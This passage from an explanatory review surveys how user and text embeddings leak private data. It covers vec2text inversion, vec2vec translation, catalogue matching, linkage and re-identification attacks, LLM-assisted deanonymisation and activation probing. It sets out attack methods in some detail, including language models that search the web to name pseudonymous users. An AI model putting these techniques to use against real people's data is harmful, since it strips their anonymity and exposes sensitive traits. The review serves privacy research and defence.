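Both systems were built for research on interpretation, and similar methods have since been applied to other data. *ctELM* (2026), for example, decodes embeddings of clinical trials. An attacker with access to the vectors could use either system to turn a table of numbers into a searchable list of themes or a paragraph about each person, but would still need auxiliary data. Kozaczuk and colleagues warn that their method makes it easier to infer sensitive traits, such as recent life events, for anyone who has both the embeddings and the histories of the example users.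 Tennenholtz and colleagues trained on 80% of their users, about 130,000 people, and needed ten rated films for each. The company that computed the embeddings has all of its users' histories. A marketing firm that receives only a nightly file of vectors has none, though it might get some by paying customers to share theirs.

### Recovering text by guessing and correcting

Neither system tries to list what a person did. With text embeddings, researchers have tried from the start to recover the exact input. Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, recovered between 50% and 70% of the words in a sentence from its embedding, but not their order. With 10 to 50 labelled sentences per author, they also identified authors among hundreds of candidates 1.5 to 3 times as well as earlier methods based on writing style.

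Three years later, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, recovered whole passages word for word. Their method, vec2text, assumes that the attacker can run the encoder, as anybody can who pays for a commercial one. The attacker looks for the text x that maximises

cos(φ(x), e)

where e is the stolen embedding and φ is the encoder. Trying every possible text would take far too long, so vec2text works towards the answer in rounds. A network trained on millions of passages and their embeddings writes a first guess. The attacker runs the encoder on this guess and compares the result with the stolen vector. A second network receives both vectors, the difference between them and the guessed text, and writes a corrected version. The attacker embeds that version in turn, and so on, for up to 50 rounds. In its strongest form, the method keeps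 several candidate texts at each round and continues with those whose embeddings come closest.

The attack works because it corrects its guesses. On Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens, roughly two dozen words, the first guess was never exactly right. After 50 rounds of correction with several candidates, the attack recovered 92% of the passages exactly. The researchers also tried hospital notes cut to the same length, with the patients' real names replaced by invented ones. They recovered 89% of the full names, but only 26% of the notes word for word. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the main experiments with similar results and also recovered some leaked passwords, even though passwords have little meaning for an encoder to capture. Adding random noise to the vectors, or storing each number with less precision, made the attack less effective.

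In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained the method against current commercial encoders from OpenAI and Mistral. They tested it on 800 texts of each type, all between 60 and 80 characters long. The table gives the percentage of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and spaces at either end.

| Type of text | GTR-base (older, open) | Mistral (mistral-embed) | OpenAI (text-embedding-3-small) |
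|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8 | 31.6 | 47.4 |
| General instructions | 11.1 | 18.5 | 24.5 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1 | 12.6 | 19.8 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 9.9 | 14.4 |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0 | 7.0 | 9.8 |

These rates are lower than the 92% reported earlier partly because Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five rounds and kept one candidate at a time. An attacker who ran more rounds and kept more candidates would probably recover more. Training the attack on OpenAI's encoder took about two and a half days on five graphics processors, which a small company could afford.

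The 47.4% for health-related text comes from short chatbot requests containing words such as "symptom" or "doctor", so it can't be assumed to apply to medical records. Many such requests follow stock patterns ("What are the symptoms of..."), which a language model may be able to guess with little help from the embedding. The experiment had no comparison without the embedding, so it's unknown how much such guessing contributed. Still, people do type short requests into chatbots, and if a system stores an embedding of every message, an attacker could try to recover each one separately.

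Later attacks need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) compares several of them. ZSInvert and Zero2Text have no training stage of their own and use an ordinary language model to search for matching text, guided by the encoder's responses. TEIA never queries the encoder, but it requires a small leaked set of texts with their embeddings. *Privacy Risks of LLM-Empowered Recommender Systems* (2025) adapts vec2text to rebuild a recommender's prompts from its outputs.

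Long passages are much harder to reconstruct than short ones. With an older OpenAI encoder, Morris and colleagues exactly recovered 61% of passages of about 32 tokens, but only 8% of passages of about 81 tokens. In *Understanding Privacy Risks of Embeddings Induced by Large Language Models*, Zhu, Shao and colleagues (2024) used a language model to lengthen texts from an average of 20 words to 80. The reconstruction score, based on shared words, fell by more than 43% for one combination of attacker and encoder. They attribute this to the vector's fixed size, since a longer text has to be represented by the same number of values.

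An imperfect reconstruction can still reveal important facts. When Zhu and colleagues reconstructed short biographies, they could identify the person's nationality and occupation from the result about 94% of the time. With emergency-room notes, which were more than twice as long as the biographies, they could recover blood pressure readings at best about 25% of the time. General facts seem easier to recover from a rough reconstruction than specific numbers.

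### Matching items against a public catalogue

Recommenders often embed their product descriptions with a text encoder. An attacker who wants to know which product a vector stands for can search a public catalogue instead of reconstructing the description. In *Encoded but Exposed*, Linda Beková and Rodrigo Alves tested this on films and books. Their attacker embeds every catalogue entry with the same encoder and guesses the one with the highest cosine similarity to the leaked vector. This attack requires no training.

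They measured success by mean reciprocal rank, the average of scores that are 1 when the right item comes first in the attacker's list, 1/2 when it comes second, 1/3 when it comes third, and so on. The table shows the results for one of their six encoders with 5,000 films or books, where random guessing would score about 0.002. The attacker had either the titles alone or descriptions that a language model had written independently.

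| What the company embedded | Films, from titles | Films, from descriptions | Books, from titles | Books, from descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title and description | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Description only | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Obfuscated description | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

The attack works even when the company and the attacker share no text, because two descriptions of the same film mean much the same thing. For the last row, a language model rewrote each description to keep the general plot but remove names, titles and other identifiers. This nearly defeated an attacker who had only film titles, but an attacker with descriptions still reached 0.33, far better than chance. The rewriting also made the recommender's predicted ratings and film rankings less accurate.

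Knowing that a vector stands for *Titanic* reveals something private only when the vector is part of a person's history. Some designs, such as the one by Ning and colleagues, produce a vector for each event before condensing the vectors. If a company used a text encoder for its items and stored a person's history as a list of item vectors, an attacker could look up each one.

*Encoded but Exposed* also describes how an attacker could go from identifying items to identifying users. The attacker has a table of anonymous users' film ratings, with embeddings in place of the film names, and knows a few of the target's ratings, perhaps from conversation. For each anonymous user, the attacker takes each film the target is known to have rated, finds the most similar film to which that user gave the same rating, and adds up the similarities. The user with the highest total is the most likely match,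 and that user's other ratings then reveal the target's history.

Success rose quickly with the number of known ratings. Obfuscated descriptions made a substantial difference only against an attacker who had only titles. An attacker with descriptions doesn't need to identify every film correctly, because a set of films similar to the correct ones can be distinctive enough. This attack uses a full table of ratings, so it doesn't show that anyone can recover the ratings from a single user vector.

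### An attacker without the encoder

Vec2text and catalogue matching both rely on the encoder that produced the stolen vectors, so a company might hope to protect itself by keeping its choice of encoder secret or training its own.

Keeping the choice of encoder secret is weak protection when the encoder is a well-known one. Raelijohn and colleagues identified the encoder behind a search system from the documents it returned. They sent it unusual queries, such as strings of random letters, and eliminated every candidate encoder that would have retrieved different documents. *Encoded but Exposed* instead trained a small autoencoder on the output of each candidate and checked which autoencoder best rebuilt the stolen vectors. In every case tested, the best one had been trained on the output of the correct encoder. Both methods work only if the encoder is among the attacker's candidates.

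*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) goes further with vec2vec, a method that translates vectors from an unknown encoder into the space of a known one. The attacker has a set of stolen vectors and a second set they made themselves from unrelated texts. No text appears in both sets, so vec2vec has to learn the translation without matched pairs.

The method depends on the fact that different encoders arrange texts in similar ways. Two messages about football will be close together in either space, even though the individual numbers have nothing in common. Vec2vec consists of networks that convert each space into a shared one and back again, and several requirements guide their training:

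- Translated vectors must be so similar to real ones that another network, trained to tell them apart, cannot do it.
- A vector that goes to the other space and back must return to where it started.
- The dot products between vectors must stay the same after translation, so that texts which were close together remain close.

A rotation like the one applied to Ana's vector leaves the dot products unchanged, so it gives little protection against this kind of attack.

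Jha and colleagues tested the translation on batches of 8,192 texts. Depending on the pair of text encoders, between 82% and 100% of translated vectors were closer to the true vector of the same text than to any other. The best average cosine similarity between translated and true vectors was 0.92. They trained with a million vectors from each encoder, but in one test, 50,000 stolen vectors were enough to match 81% correctly instead of 92%, while 10,000 were enough for only 1%. A company with a few thousand records is therefore harder to attack this way than one with millions.

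Even when a vector is translated well, the text reconstructed from it may be poor. The researchers applied an inversion method to translated vectors of 50 emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company. For the best pair of encoders, GPT-4o judged that the output revealed some information about 80% of the emails, which is a much weaker standard than word-for-word recovery. One email that began with "Enron Bashing on Frontline" was reconstructed as a garbled sentence about employees' complaints to the public.

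Medical records were harder still. An attack counted as successful if a disease mentioned in the record was among the ten best guesses out of 2,673. For encoders built on different underlying models, the attack succeeded on 9% to 36% of records after translation, compared with 76% to 100% when the attacker had the original encoder. Lacking the encoder still makes the attack much less successful, but no longer rules it out.

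It is unclear whether any of this carries over to behavioural vectors. Jha and colleagues tested only text encoders, apart from CLIP, which was trained on images as well as text and gave worse results. A bank's payments and a streaming service's films may have much less structure in common than English texts on different subjects, which still share a language. An attacker would also need a second population whose behaviour resembled that of the first.

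### Why exact histories are harder to recover than themes

Text inversion works best on short passages, because few other sensible passages have nearly the same vector. A behavioural vector usually summarises dozens or thousands of events, and very different histories can produce the same vector.

Suppose the encoder in the film example averages the vectors of the films a person has watched. One person watches A once and D twice, which gives an average of (4/3, 4/3). Another watches B twice and C once, which gives the same average. They have no film in common, but their vectors are identical, so no attack can tell the vectors apart. The vector does reveal that both people watch a mixture of horror and romance, but not the order in which they watched the films.

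Matrix factorisation is more revealing in one respect, because an attacker who also has the film vectors can estimate what a person would think of every film in the catalogue. The estimates cover films the person has never seen, such as D in Ben's case, so they don't show which films the person has watched.

Real vectors are longer, so different histories are less likely to produce exactly the same one, but there are also many more possible histories. The smaller MovieLens dataset contains 3,706 films, from which a person could choose 50 in more than 10¹¹³ ways. An attacker could not test them all, although a better search method might not need to. Neither Kozaczuk and colleagues nor Tennenholtz and colleagues tried to recover a list of events, so judgements about how hard it would be rest more on reasoning than on measurement.

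In the Taobao benchmark of Liu and colleagues, a single soft token did very well at identifying a person's last clicks, but there are reasons not to rely too much on this result. It may reflect the fact that encoders that predict the next event give extra weight to recent ones. The language model also chose from a list of options, which is easier than naming the items unaided, though an attacker with a catalogue has such a list too.

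Short histories are also much easier to recover. If an encoder averages item vectors and the person has only one recorded purchase, the user's vector is the item's vector, and an attacker who has the item vectors can look up the item. Two purchases from a catalogue of 3,706 items could be any of about 6.9 million pairs, which an ordinary computer can check in seconds. A new customer's embedding may therefore reveal which items they bought.

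## Can an embedding without a name be linked to a person?

The marketing firm's nightly file of customer vectors contains no names, but the rows are not anonymous, because people behave differently from one another and change their habits slowly. Suppose a customer buys coffee at the same station every weekday and pays a riding school every month. He will probably do the same next month, and few other customers do both. An encoder that summarises behaviour well will therefore give him similar vectors for the two months, some distance from most other people's. An analyst who knows that the second vector is his can guess that the first is too. This is called re-identification, and an attack that does it by matching records is called a linkage attack.

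### How a linkage attack works

The attacker takes a record of a known person's behaviour, such as a month of purchases, and runs the encoder on it. The attacker then finds the stored vector nearest to the resulting one.

In the film example, suppose the stored vectors have random codes instead of names, and the attacker knows how Ana rated the films she watched a month later. The encoder turns these newer ratings into (1.9, 1.2). This is 0.2 from Ana's stored vector, 1.2 from Ben's and 2.1 from Chloe's, so the attacker picks the closest row and correctly identifies it as Ana's.

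Some vector is always the nearest, even if Ana isn't in the file. A careful attacker therefore accepts a match only if it passes a threshold, for example if the nearest vector is much closer than the second nearest. Raising the threshold usually increases precision, the share of accepted matches that are correct. It also reduces recall, the share of people in the file whom the attacker correctly finds. Both tend to be lower in a larger file, where more strangers have vectors near the target's, and in an older one, because the target's habits have had longer to change.

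The attacker doesn't always need the encoder. If a company gives every customer a new random code each month but keeps the same encoder, an analyst with two monthly files can match the rows by comparing their embeddings directly. A short history can also be enough. If Ana has mentioned that she gave A a 4 and C a 2, an attacker who has the film vectors can find her stored vector because it is the only one that produces both ratings.

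Linkage attacks on behavioural data are older than the current encoders. In 2006, Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 unnamed subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, asked how much an attacker would need to know about a subscriber to find their record. Their program scores every record by how well its ratings and dates match what the attacker knows. It gives each film a weight of 1/log(s), where s is the number of subscribers who rated it, so an obscure film counts for more than a blockbuster. The program accepts the highest-scoring record only if its score exceeds the second highest by more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores.

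Eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of records, even if two of the eight were wrong and the dates were up to 14 days off. Two ratings, with dates accurate to three days, were enough for 68%. Without any dates, eight films outside the 500 most-rated were still enough to single out 84% of subscribers, even if two of the films were wrong. These figures are for complete lists of ratings. They can't be used as success rates for embeddings, because a user embedding normally contains no such list and no dates to compare.

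### The best possible attacker

In *Measuring Re-identification Risk*, Carey, Dick and colleagues at Google (2023) calculate the highest success rate an attacker could achieve when re-identifying users. Their theory covers any representation of a user, from a single interest label to a vector. Suppose there are n users and m possible representations. Because the system may choose a user's representation partly at random, the theory describes it with an n × m table P, where P[i, o] is the probability that user i gets representation o.

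The attacker sees the representation of one randomly chosen user and has to name that user. The strongest attacker knows the whole table. For each representation o, the best guess is the user most likely to produce it, and the attacker's chance of success is

(1/n) Σₒ maxᵢ P[i, o]

The factor 1/n is the chance that any given user is chosen. For each representation, the attacker can name only one user and is right only when that user produced it, so choosing the largest probability in each column gives the highest total.

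As an example, suppose an advertising system describes each of the three film viewers by one label, chosen at random according to their tastes.

| | Horror | Romance |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Ben | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chloe | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The attacker answers "Ben" to horror and "Chloe" to romance and is right (0.9 + 0.8)/3 = 57% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The risk is very uneven, because the attacker recognises Ben 90% of the time, Chloe 80% of the time and Ana never.

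Each probability is at most 1, so the sum over m representations is at most m, and the success rate is at most m/n. With 350 possible interest topics and a million users, even an attacker who knows everyone's tastes exactly succeeds at most 0.035% of the time. If each user has one fixed representation and shares it with at least k − 1 others, the success rate is at most 1/k.

This protection disappears quickly as the attacker sees more topics from the same person. With two topics, there are 122,500 possible ordered pairs, which raises the limit for a million users to about 12%. With three, there are almost 43 million possible sequences, more than there are users, so the limit no longer constrains the attacker.

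A vector of 256 numbers has far more possible values than that. If an encoder gives each of n users a fixed vector that nobody else has, each vector adds 1 to the sum, and the formula gives n/n, or 100%. A unique dense vector therefore offers no protection from an attacker who knows which vector belongs to whom. Carey and colleagues prove their results only for finite sets of representations, but they believe the theory extends to dense embeddings.

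An analyst who has the whole file can also identify people by elimination. Carey and colleagues give an example with two users. Each user produces a unique label half the time and a label shared with the other user the rest of the time. An attacker who sees only one user's label identifies that user correctly 75% of the time. An attacker who sees both users' labels is right 87.5% of the time, because recognising either user also identifies the other.

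Real attackers don't know the table and have to estimate it from earlier observations. The researchers tested such attackers on the Topics API, which Google designed to replace tracking cookies in its Chrome browser. Each week, the browser sends a website one of the person's five main interests or, 5% of the time, a random topic. Two websites could compare the topics they receive to find visitors they have in common. In a simulation with 10 million users, the best attack matched fewer than 3% of people after eight periods. That would still be up to 300,000 people, and a random guess would be right once in 10 million tries. In a public dataset of about a million music listeners, four randomly chosen songs in each of two databases were enough to match about 1% of the listeners.

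The upper limits also depend on the assumption that the attacker has no other information about the users. Carey and colleagues consider this realistic for an employee of a company with strict internal controls. It is much less realistic for a data broker, who may already know where the users live and shop.

### Recognising people weeks later

If the attacker's information comes from a different month than the stored vector, success depends on how much people's behaviour changes. In *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time*, Creţu, Monti and colleagues (2022) measured this for 43,606 customers of a mobile phone company. They trained an encoder to recognise people from a week of calls and texts. The encoder received statistics such as how often a person communicates and how long they usually wait between interactions, but no phone numbers or message contents.

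Each training step uses three vectors: h and h⁺ come from the same person in different periods, and h⁻ comes from somebody else. The encoder learns to minimise

max(0, ‖h − h⁺‖ − ‖h − h⁻‖ + λ)

The loss is zero when h is closer to the person's other vector than to the stranger's vector by at least the margin λ. To identify someone, the attacker encodes a week of behaviour known to be that person's and looks for the nearest vector from an earlier week.

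| What the attacker has for the known week | Identified 1 week later | Identified 20 weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own calls and texts | 14.7% | 5.8% |
| Also those of the person's contacts | 52.4% | 24.3% |

Random guessing would succeed about 0.002% of the time. With the contacts' data, the right person was among the ten nearest candidates 77% of the time after one week. The success rate fell in weeks with a national holiday, which suggests the encoder relies on people's weekly routines. With 16 weeks of known behaviour instead of one, the attack identified 66% of people.

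Accuracy also declines gradually over time for other behaviour. *Expanding the attack surface* (2022) reports that, for profiles made from people's locations, accuracy falls by 0.93 percentage points for each additional week between the two recordings.

How easily an embedding can be linked to a person depends heavily on how the encoder was trained. An older method based on hand-made features identified only 0.3% of the phone customers, or 8.3% when Creţu and colleagues also gave it their behavioural statistics. An encoder that a company builds to recommend films or predict payments is not trained specifically to tell individuals apart, so its vectors may be harder to link than those from an encoder that is.

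An attacker might be able to make up for this if the random codes in the nightly file stay the same for a few weeks. The analyst would then have several vectors for each customer and could train a small network to place vectors from the same customer close together. That network might also work on other customers. In a separate test by Creţu and colleagues, the encoder did almost as well on people it had not seen in training (61.5%) as on those it had (62.2%).

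Schmitt, Gieseler and colleagues (2026) used no trained encoder in *Beyond Screen Time*, a September 2026 study of logs showing when people opened certain phone apps. They split each person's log into an earlier and a later half and described each half by a vector. The vector records the share of activity in each 45-minute slot, the share in each app, and how often the person moved from one app to another. They then matched the halves by cosine similarity.

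| Group | People | Random guess | Timing only | Timing, apps and transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish teenagers | 243 | 0.4% | 18.5% | 22.2% |
| Young people in Germany | 262 | 0.4% | 13.7% | 21.8% |
| Users worldwide | 1,467 | 0.07% | 8.3% | 15.3% |

An institution involved in the German study had decided that it needed no formal ethics vote, partly because the data were not suitable for identifying individuals.

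These rates would probably be lower in a company's full customer base, because even the largest group has fewer than 1,500 people. The two halves are also consecutive. In the German and worldwide groups, participants chose which apps to log. A choice that stays the same in both halves makes matching easier but reveals little about daily behaviour. The worldwide logs use a single time zone, so the timing partly reflects where in the world a person lives.

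### Unique records and identified people

Many striking figures about behavioural data concern uniqueness. A record is unique if no other record in the dataset fits the same facts. *Temporal Limits of Privacy in Human Behavior* (Sekara, Mones and Jonsson, 2018) examined which apps 3.5 million Android users had used over a year. Knowing four of a user's apps was enough to single out 91.2% of users if the attacker chose the least popular ones, but only 21.8% if the attacker chose at random.

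Being part of a larger population does little to hide people with unusual apps. Five apps chosen for rarity singled out 96.6% of users among one million people and 92.7% among 3.5 million. With five random apps, the share fell from 45.9% to 32.1%. Sekara and colleagues extrapolate that five rare apps would still single out 75% to 80% of 35 million people, but they describe this estimate as highly uncertain.

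The paper also says that singling out a record does not provide a name. The apps in its test come from the same dataset that the attacker searches, so they always match the right record. A real attacker needs data from another source, which may cover different weeks or contain mistakes. To link the record to a named person, at least one of the two datasets has to contain a name.

*Browsing behavior exposes identities on the Web* (Oliveira, Yang and colleagues, 2023) analysed the browsing data of 2,148 Germans from October 2018. It found that 95% of them had a set of four most-visited websites that no one else in the data shared. An observer who could see visits to only the 100 most popular sites could still single out 82% of people by the five of those sites they visited most.

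Beugin and McDaniel (2024), in *A Public and Reproducible Assessment of the Topics API on Real Data*, then simulated Google's system for 1,207 of the same people, because Google's tests relied on private data. Each week, at least 93% of users had a unique set of five main topics. However, two websites that each received one topic per user could link only 2% of users, and 4% after three topics. Each site receives only a small part of a user's profile, and the profile changes. Roughly half of the users kept at least three of their five topics from one week to the next, but only about 5% kept all five.

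Reported re-identification rates are higher for the full browsing histories. The 2025 version of *Browsing behavior exposes identities on the Web* splits ten hours of a person's browsing in half and reports re-identifying 60% of people by their five most-visited sites and 90% by their fifteen most-visited. These rates are hard to interpret because the stated test is whether the list stays the same in both halves. A list of fifteen sites has more opportunities to change than a list of five, which would suggest a lower rate.

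To look for names, Narayanan and Shmatikov compared the Netflix records with the public ratings of a few dozen users of IMDb, a film website where people often post under their real names. The best-matching Netflix record was 28 standard deviations ahead of the next best for one user and 15 for another. For nearly all the others, the lead was no more than 2. Many of those people may not have been in the data, since Netflix had published only about an eighth of its subscribers' records. The researchers could not confirm the two strong matches with certainty. One of the two matched records contained ratings that suggested the person's political and religious views, which his public ratings did not reveal.

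Auxiliary data may be harder to find for a user embedding. A supermarket knows the names of its loyalty-card holders and what they buy there, but a payment company's vector summarises their spending everywhere. If the supermarket ran the encoder on its own records, the resulting vector might be far from the one the payment company stores for the same customer. A spouse or accountant who can see the whole bank statement would have a much better chance of making the link, though only for a few people. The company that computes the embeddings usually has the names already. None of the studies above tested how well partial histories match the vectors that companies use.

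Linking two unnamed records can still harm the person they describe, because it combines what each record reveals. If one record is later tied to a name, the records linked to it are too. Narayanan and Shmatikov warn that somebody whose Netflix history has become public can't later discuss those films under a new pseudonym without risking recognition. European regulators treat the ability to link records in this way as a sign that data are not anonymous.

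### Letting a language model check the matches

A nearest-vector search often ranks the right person near the top of the list but not first. A human investigator could compare the leading candidates, but doing this for thousands of people would take too long. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues used language models to make these comparisons in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (February 2026).

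The main test tries to match 987 LinkedIn profiles, which carry real names, to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. A language model summarises what each account reveals about its owner, and an encoder turns the summaries into text embeddings. For each LinkedIn profile, the system retrieves the 100 Hacker News accounts with the nearest embeddings. One language model picks the most likely match or none, and a stronger one checks the match and rates its confidence in it. The attacker chooses how high that confidence must be to accept a match.

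| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embedding search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search, then language models | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The language models help most when the attacker can tolerate few mistakes. They also make the attack less sensitive to the number of accounts. As that number grew from 1,000 to 89,000, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% to 55% with the language models and from 48% to 27% with the search alone. Extrapolating to a million accounts gives about 45% and 12%, respectively.

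The people in this test are probably easier to find than most. They had not been trying to stay anonymous, since all of them had posted a link to their LinkedIn profile on Hacker News, though the researchers removed these links before the test. Every LinkedIn profile also had a match to find. In another test, the researchers split each Reddit user's comment history into two parts, leaving out a year in between. The full attack still matched about a third of 5,000 users at 99% precision, from a pool of 10,000.

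In a third test, the system matched people by the films they discussed in different Reddit communities. At 90% precision, it found 3% of those who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

Lermen and colleagues also tested language models that search the web themselves, so nobody has to assemble a list of candidates. The models correctly named 226 of 338 Hacker News users from descriptions with direct identifiers removed, at a cost of one to four dollars per person. They also appear to have named 9 of 33 scientists from interview transcripts that the AI company Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details, though the researchers had to judge those matches by hand.

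All of these attacks use text that people wrote, and much of their success depends on details such as a former employer or an opinion about a particular scene. A behavioural vector contains no sentences for a language model to compare. Even a written profile generated from the vector, like those of Tennenholtz and colleagues, would mostly describe general tastes. Without more specific details, the attacker would have to rely on the search step, which on its own found only 4.4% of the Hacker News users at 99% precision.

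## How much of the embedding can be read inside the language model?

The cloud company's engineer records soft tokens and activations. What he can learn from them depends on how much information about the person they contain and how easily he can extract it.

### An upper limit on what the model can reveal

Let t be a trait, u the person's embedding, q everything else in the prompt, including any written history, and a whatever an observer records, such as activations or answers. If the person's data played no part in training the model, then

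I(t; a) ≤ I(t; u, q)

where I is again shared information in bits. This is the data-processing inequality. It holds because the model computes a from u and q with the same weights for everybody, and any random choice of words has nothing to do with the person. Two people with the same embedding and the same prompt get the same activations, even if only one of them has the trait. If no method could predict the trait from the embedding and the prompt, no method can predict it from the model's activations or answers.

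The limit is less reassuring than it sounds because it applies to an observer who can extract everything the embedding contains. Real observers often use simple probes, and a language model can make information detectable to a probe that would have missed it in the embedding. In the film example, suppose that people who watch only horror (2, 0) or only romance (0, 2) live alone, while people who watch both (2, 2) or neither (0, 0) do not. A logistic regression can't separate these groups. Whatever its weights, its sums for (2, 0) and (0, 2) have the same total as its sums for (2, 2) and (0, 0), so they can't be positive for one pair and negative for the other. But if a layer of the model computes the absolute difference between the two numbers, it gets 2 for everyone who lives alone and 0 for everyone else. A simple probe on that layer would then separate the groups perfectly, although the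 layer has added no information.

The embedding and the request can also reveal much more together than either does alone. Suppose 2% of customers are pregnant. One customer's embedding multiplies the odds that she is pregnant by 5, which alone raises the probability to about 9%. Her question about which cheeses are safe to eat multiplies the odds by 4, which alone raises the probability to about 8%. If the two clues are independent, together they raise it to 29%.

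A language model's general knowledge can also replace some of the observer's labelled data, as in Mitsuhashi and colleagues' study of Amazon purchases. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) shows that off-the-shelf language models can infer private attributes from the advertisements people have been shown. A model can read advertisements directly, but it can apply its general knowledge to a behavioural vector only if it has learned what the vector means.

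### Asking the model compared with probing it

The limit doesn't apply to a model trained on the person's own history, because its weights may contain details that aren't in any embedding or prompt. In *UP5*, Hua, Ge and colleagues (2024) studied a recommender of this kind, trained on MovieLens and on a dataset of insurance purchases. It was built on P5, which turns recommendation into a text task for a language model, and used a model with about 110 million parameters.

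The prompts identified each user only by a number, such as "user_17". In one type of prompt, the model had to choose which of 100 candidate items the user would like. Another type also listed the ID numbers of items from the user's history. Neither the training data nor the prompts included the user's gender, age, occupation or marital status.

The researchers tried to obtain these attributes in three ways. They first asked the model for them in ordinary language, with some examples in the prompt. For gender on MovieLens, this gave an AUC of about 0.50, no better than guessing. They then used labelled users to train a set of soft tokens that they added to the prompt to make the model output the attribute. This raised the AUC to 0.708. Finally, they averaged the model's internal vectors for the tokens in the user's number and trained a classifier on these averages, which raised the AUC to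 0.747.

On the insurance data, the classifier predicted marital status with an AUC of 0.693 when the prompt contained only the user's number and 0.764 when it also contained the user's history. It predicted gender no better than chance, perhaps because men and women bought similar policies.

A model's failure to answer a direct question therefore doesn't show that it lacks the information. P5 had learned to output item numbers, so it had probably never learned to turn its internal vectors into a word such as "female". The trained soft tokens supplied that step. If a company asks its model for a customer's gender and gets a useless answer, an engineer with a probe may still be able to find it.

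Hua and colleagues also probed four conventional recommenders trained on MovieLens. The table gives the AUC for each attribute.

| Recommender | Gender | Age | Occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMF (matrix factorisation) | 0.802 | 0.824 | 0.613 |
| SimpleX | 0.755 | 0.794 | 0.594 |
| SASRec | 0.919 | 0.921 | 0.766 |
| BERT4Rec | 0.785 | 0.734 | 0.648 |
| P5 (language model) | 0.747 | 0.674 | 0.565 |

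P5, the language model, leaked the least. But it learned about its users from their histories and never received the other systems' vectors, so this doesn't show that passing an embedding through a language model hides traits. Comparisons between rows also need some caution. SASRec's 0.919 for gender is well above the 0.85 that Weinsberg and colleagues got from the full ratings in MovieLens. The order in which people watched films may explain some of the gap, or the test may have been easier.

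In the prompts without a history, the user's number contains no information about the person, so everything the classifier found must have come from the model's weights. But a language model can receive an injected embedding for somebody whose data it has never processed, so the scores don't transfer to injected embeddings. The gap between the results of asking the model and probing it probably does.

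Hua and colleagues also developed a protective prompt, a set of soft tokens that hides a chosen attribute. They train it to minimise

L = L_rec − λ · L_dis

where L_rec is the error in the recommendations, L_dis is the error of a classifier that tries to predict the attribute, and λ sets the balance between them. The classifier keeps training too, so the prompt has to defeat an opponent that adapts. On MovieLens, the prompt reduced the AUC for gender from 0.747 to 0.542. When the model also had the user's history, it ranked the correct film first 26.8% of the time instead of 30.3%. For marital status, the AUC fell from 0.764 to 0.500, and the share of correct first choices fell from 84.6% to 80.6%.

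The protective prompt also reduced the accuracy of the trained soft tokens from the earlier test to near chance, although the researchers had not trained it against them. But unlike methods that change the embedding itself, it leaves the model's stored information about users intact, so an engineer who can run the model without the prompt gets the original activations back.

### Where an injected vector takes effect

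*SAILRec* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) injected behavioural vectors into a language model with 7 billion parameters. It used matrix factorisation to give each user a vector of 256 numbers, converted that vector into three soft tokens, and added a fourth for the item under consideration. The model then answered yes or no to whether the person would like the item. The prompt also contained the titles of items the person had liked.

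They first measured attention, the weight a layer gives each position when it combines information from across the prompt. At the position where the model produces its answer, attention to the soft tokens was low in the early layers and higher in the middle and late ones. Their final system strengthens this pattern by reducing attention to the soft tokens in the early layers and increasing it in the late ones.

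High attention doesn't prove that the model uses the information, so the researchers also blocked the soft tokens without retraining anything. When they blocked the user's three tokens in every layer, the AUC for predicting which books people liked fell from 0.839 to 0.555. For films it fell only from 0.757 to 0.725. These scores measure the quality of the recommendations, not the prediction of personal traits. The drop for books probably overstates what the vector contributes, because a language model trained on text alone reached 0.720 on the same data. The blocked model seems to have done badly partly because it had learned to rely on the soft tokens.

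They then blocked the soft tokens for both user and item in one group of layers at a time.

| Layers with the soft tokens blocked | AUC, films | AUC, books |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.757 | 0.839 |
| First 30% | 0.675 | 0.694 |
| Middle 50% | 0.717 | 0.718 |
| Last 20% | 0.754 | 0.825 |

Blocking the early layers did the most damage, even though attention to the soft tokens was lowest there. One likely explanation is that the early layers copy information from the soft tokens to the positions of the words that follow, and later layers read it from there. If so, deleting the soft tokens' activations from a log would not remove all traces of the embedding, because an engineer could still probe the activations of those later words.

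The same system shows how training can make a user vector easier to read. Wu and colleagues gave each user three tags from lists for style, emotion and ideology, based on the items in the user's history. The ideology list for films includes "secular", "spiritual" and "utopian". They then trained the network that produces the soft tokens to place each token close to the language model's vector for the matching tag. Without this step and a similar one for items, the AUC for books was 0.812 instead of 0.839.

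An observer could guess a person's tag without any labelled users by comparing the soft token with the vectors for all the tags. The guess would be rough because the trained tokens resembled their tags only weakly. The tags also describe films and books, not the beliefs of the people who chose them. Wu and colleagues did not test whether the soft tokens or activations reveal personal traits.

### Similar answers from different internal states

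A company might check its model by changing a customer's gender and seeing whether the answers change. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) tested what such a check can miss in *Fair on the Surface?*. They introduced a benchmark, FairGap, which uses pairs of prompts that list the same books, films or games and differ only in the user's stated gender, age or race.

They ran these pairs through six openly available language models and measured two differences. The output difference compares the two lists of ten recommendations and is 0 when they are identical. The hidden difference is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the model's internal vectors. It is averaged over four depths, with more weight on depths where a probe could distinguish the attribute better.

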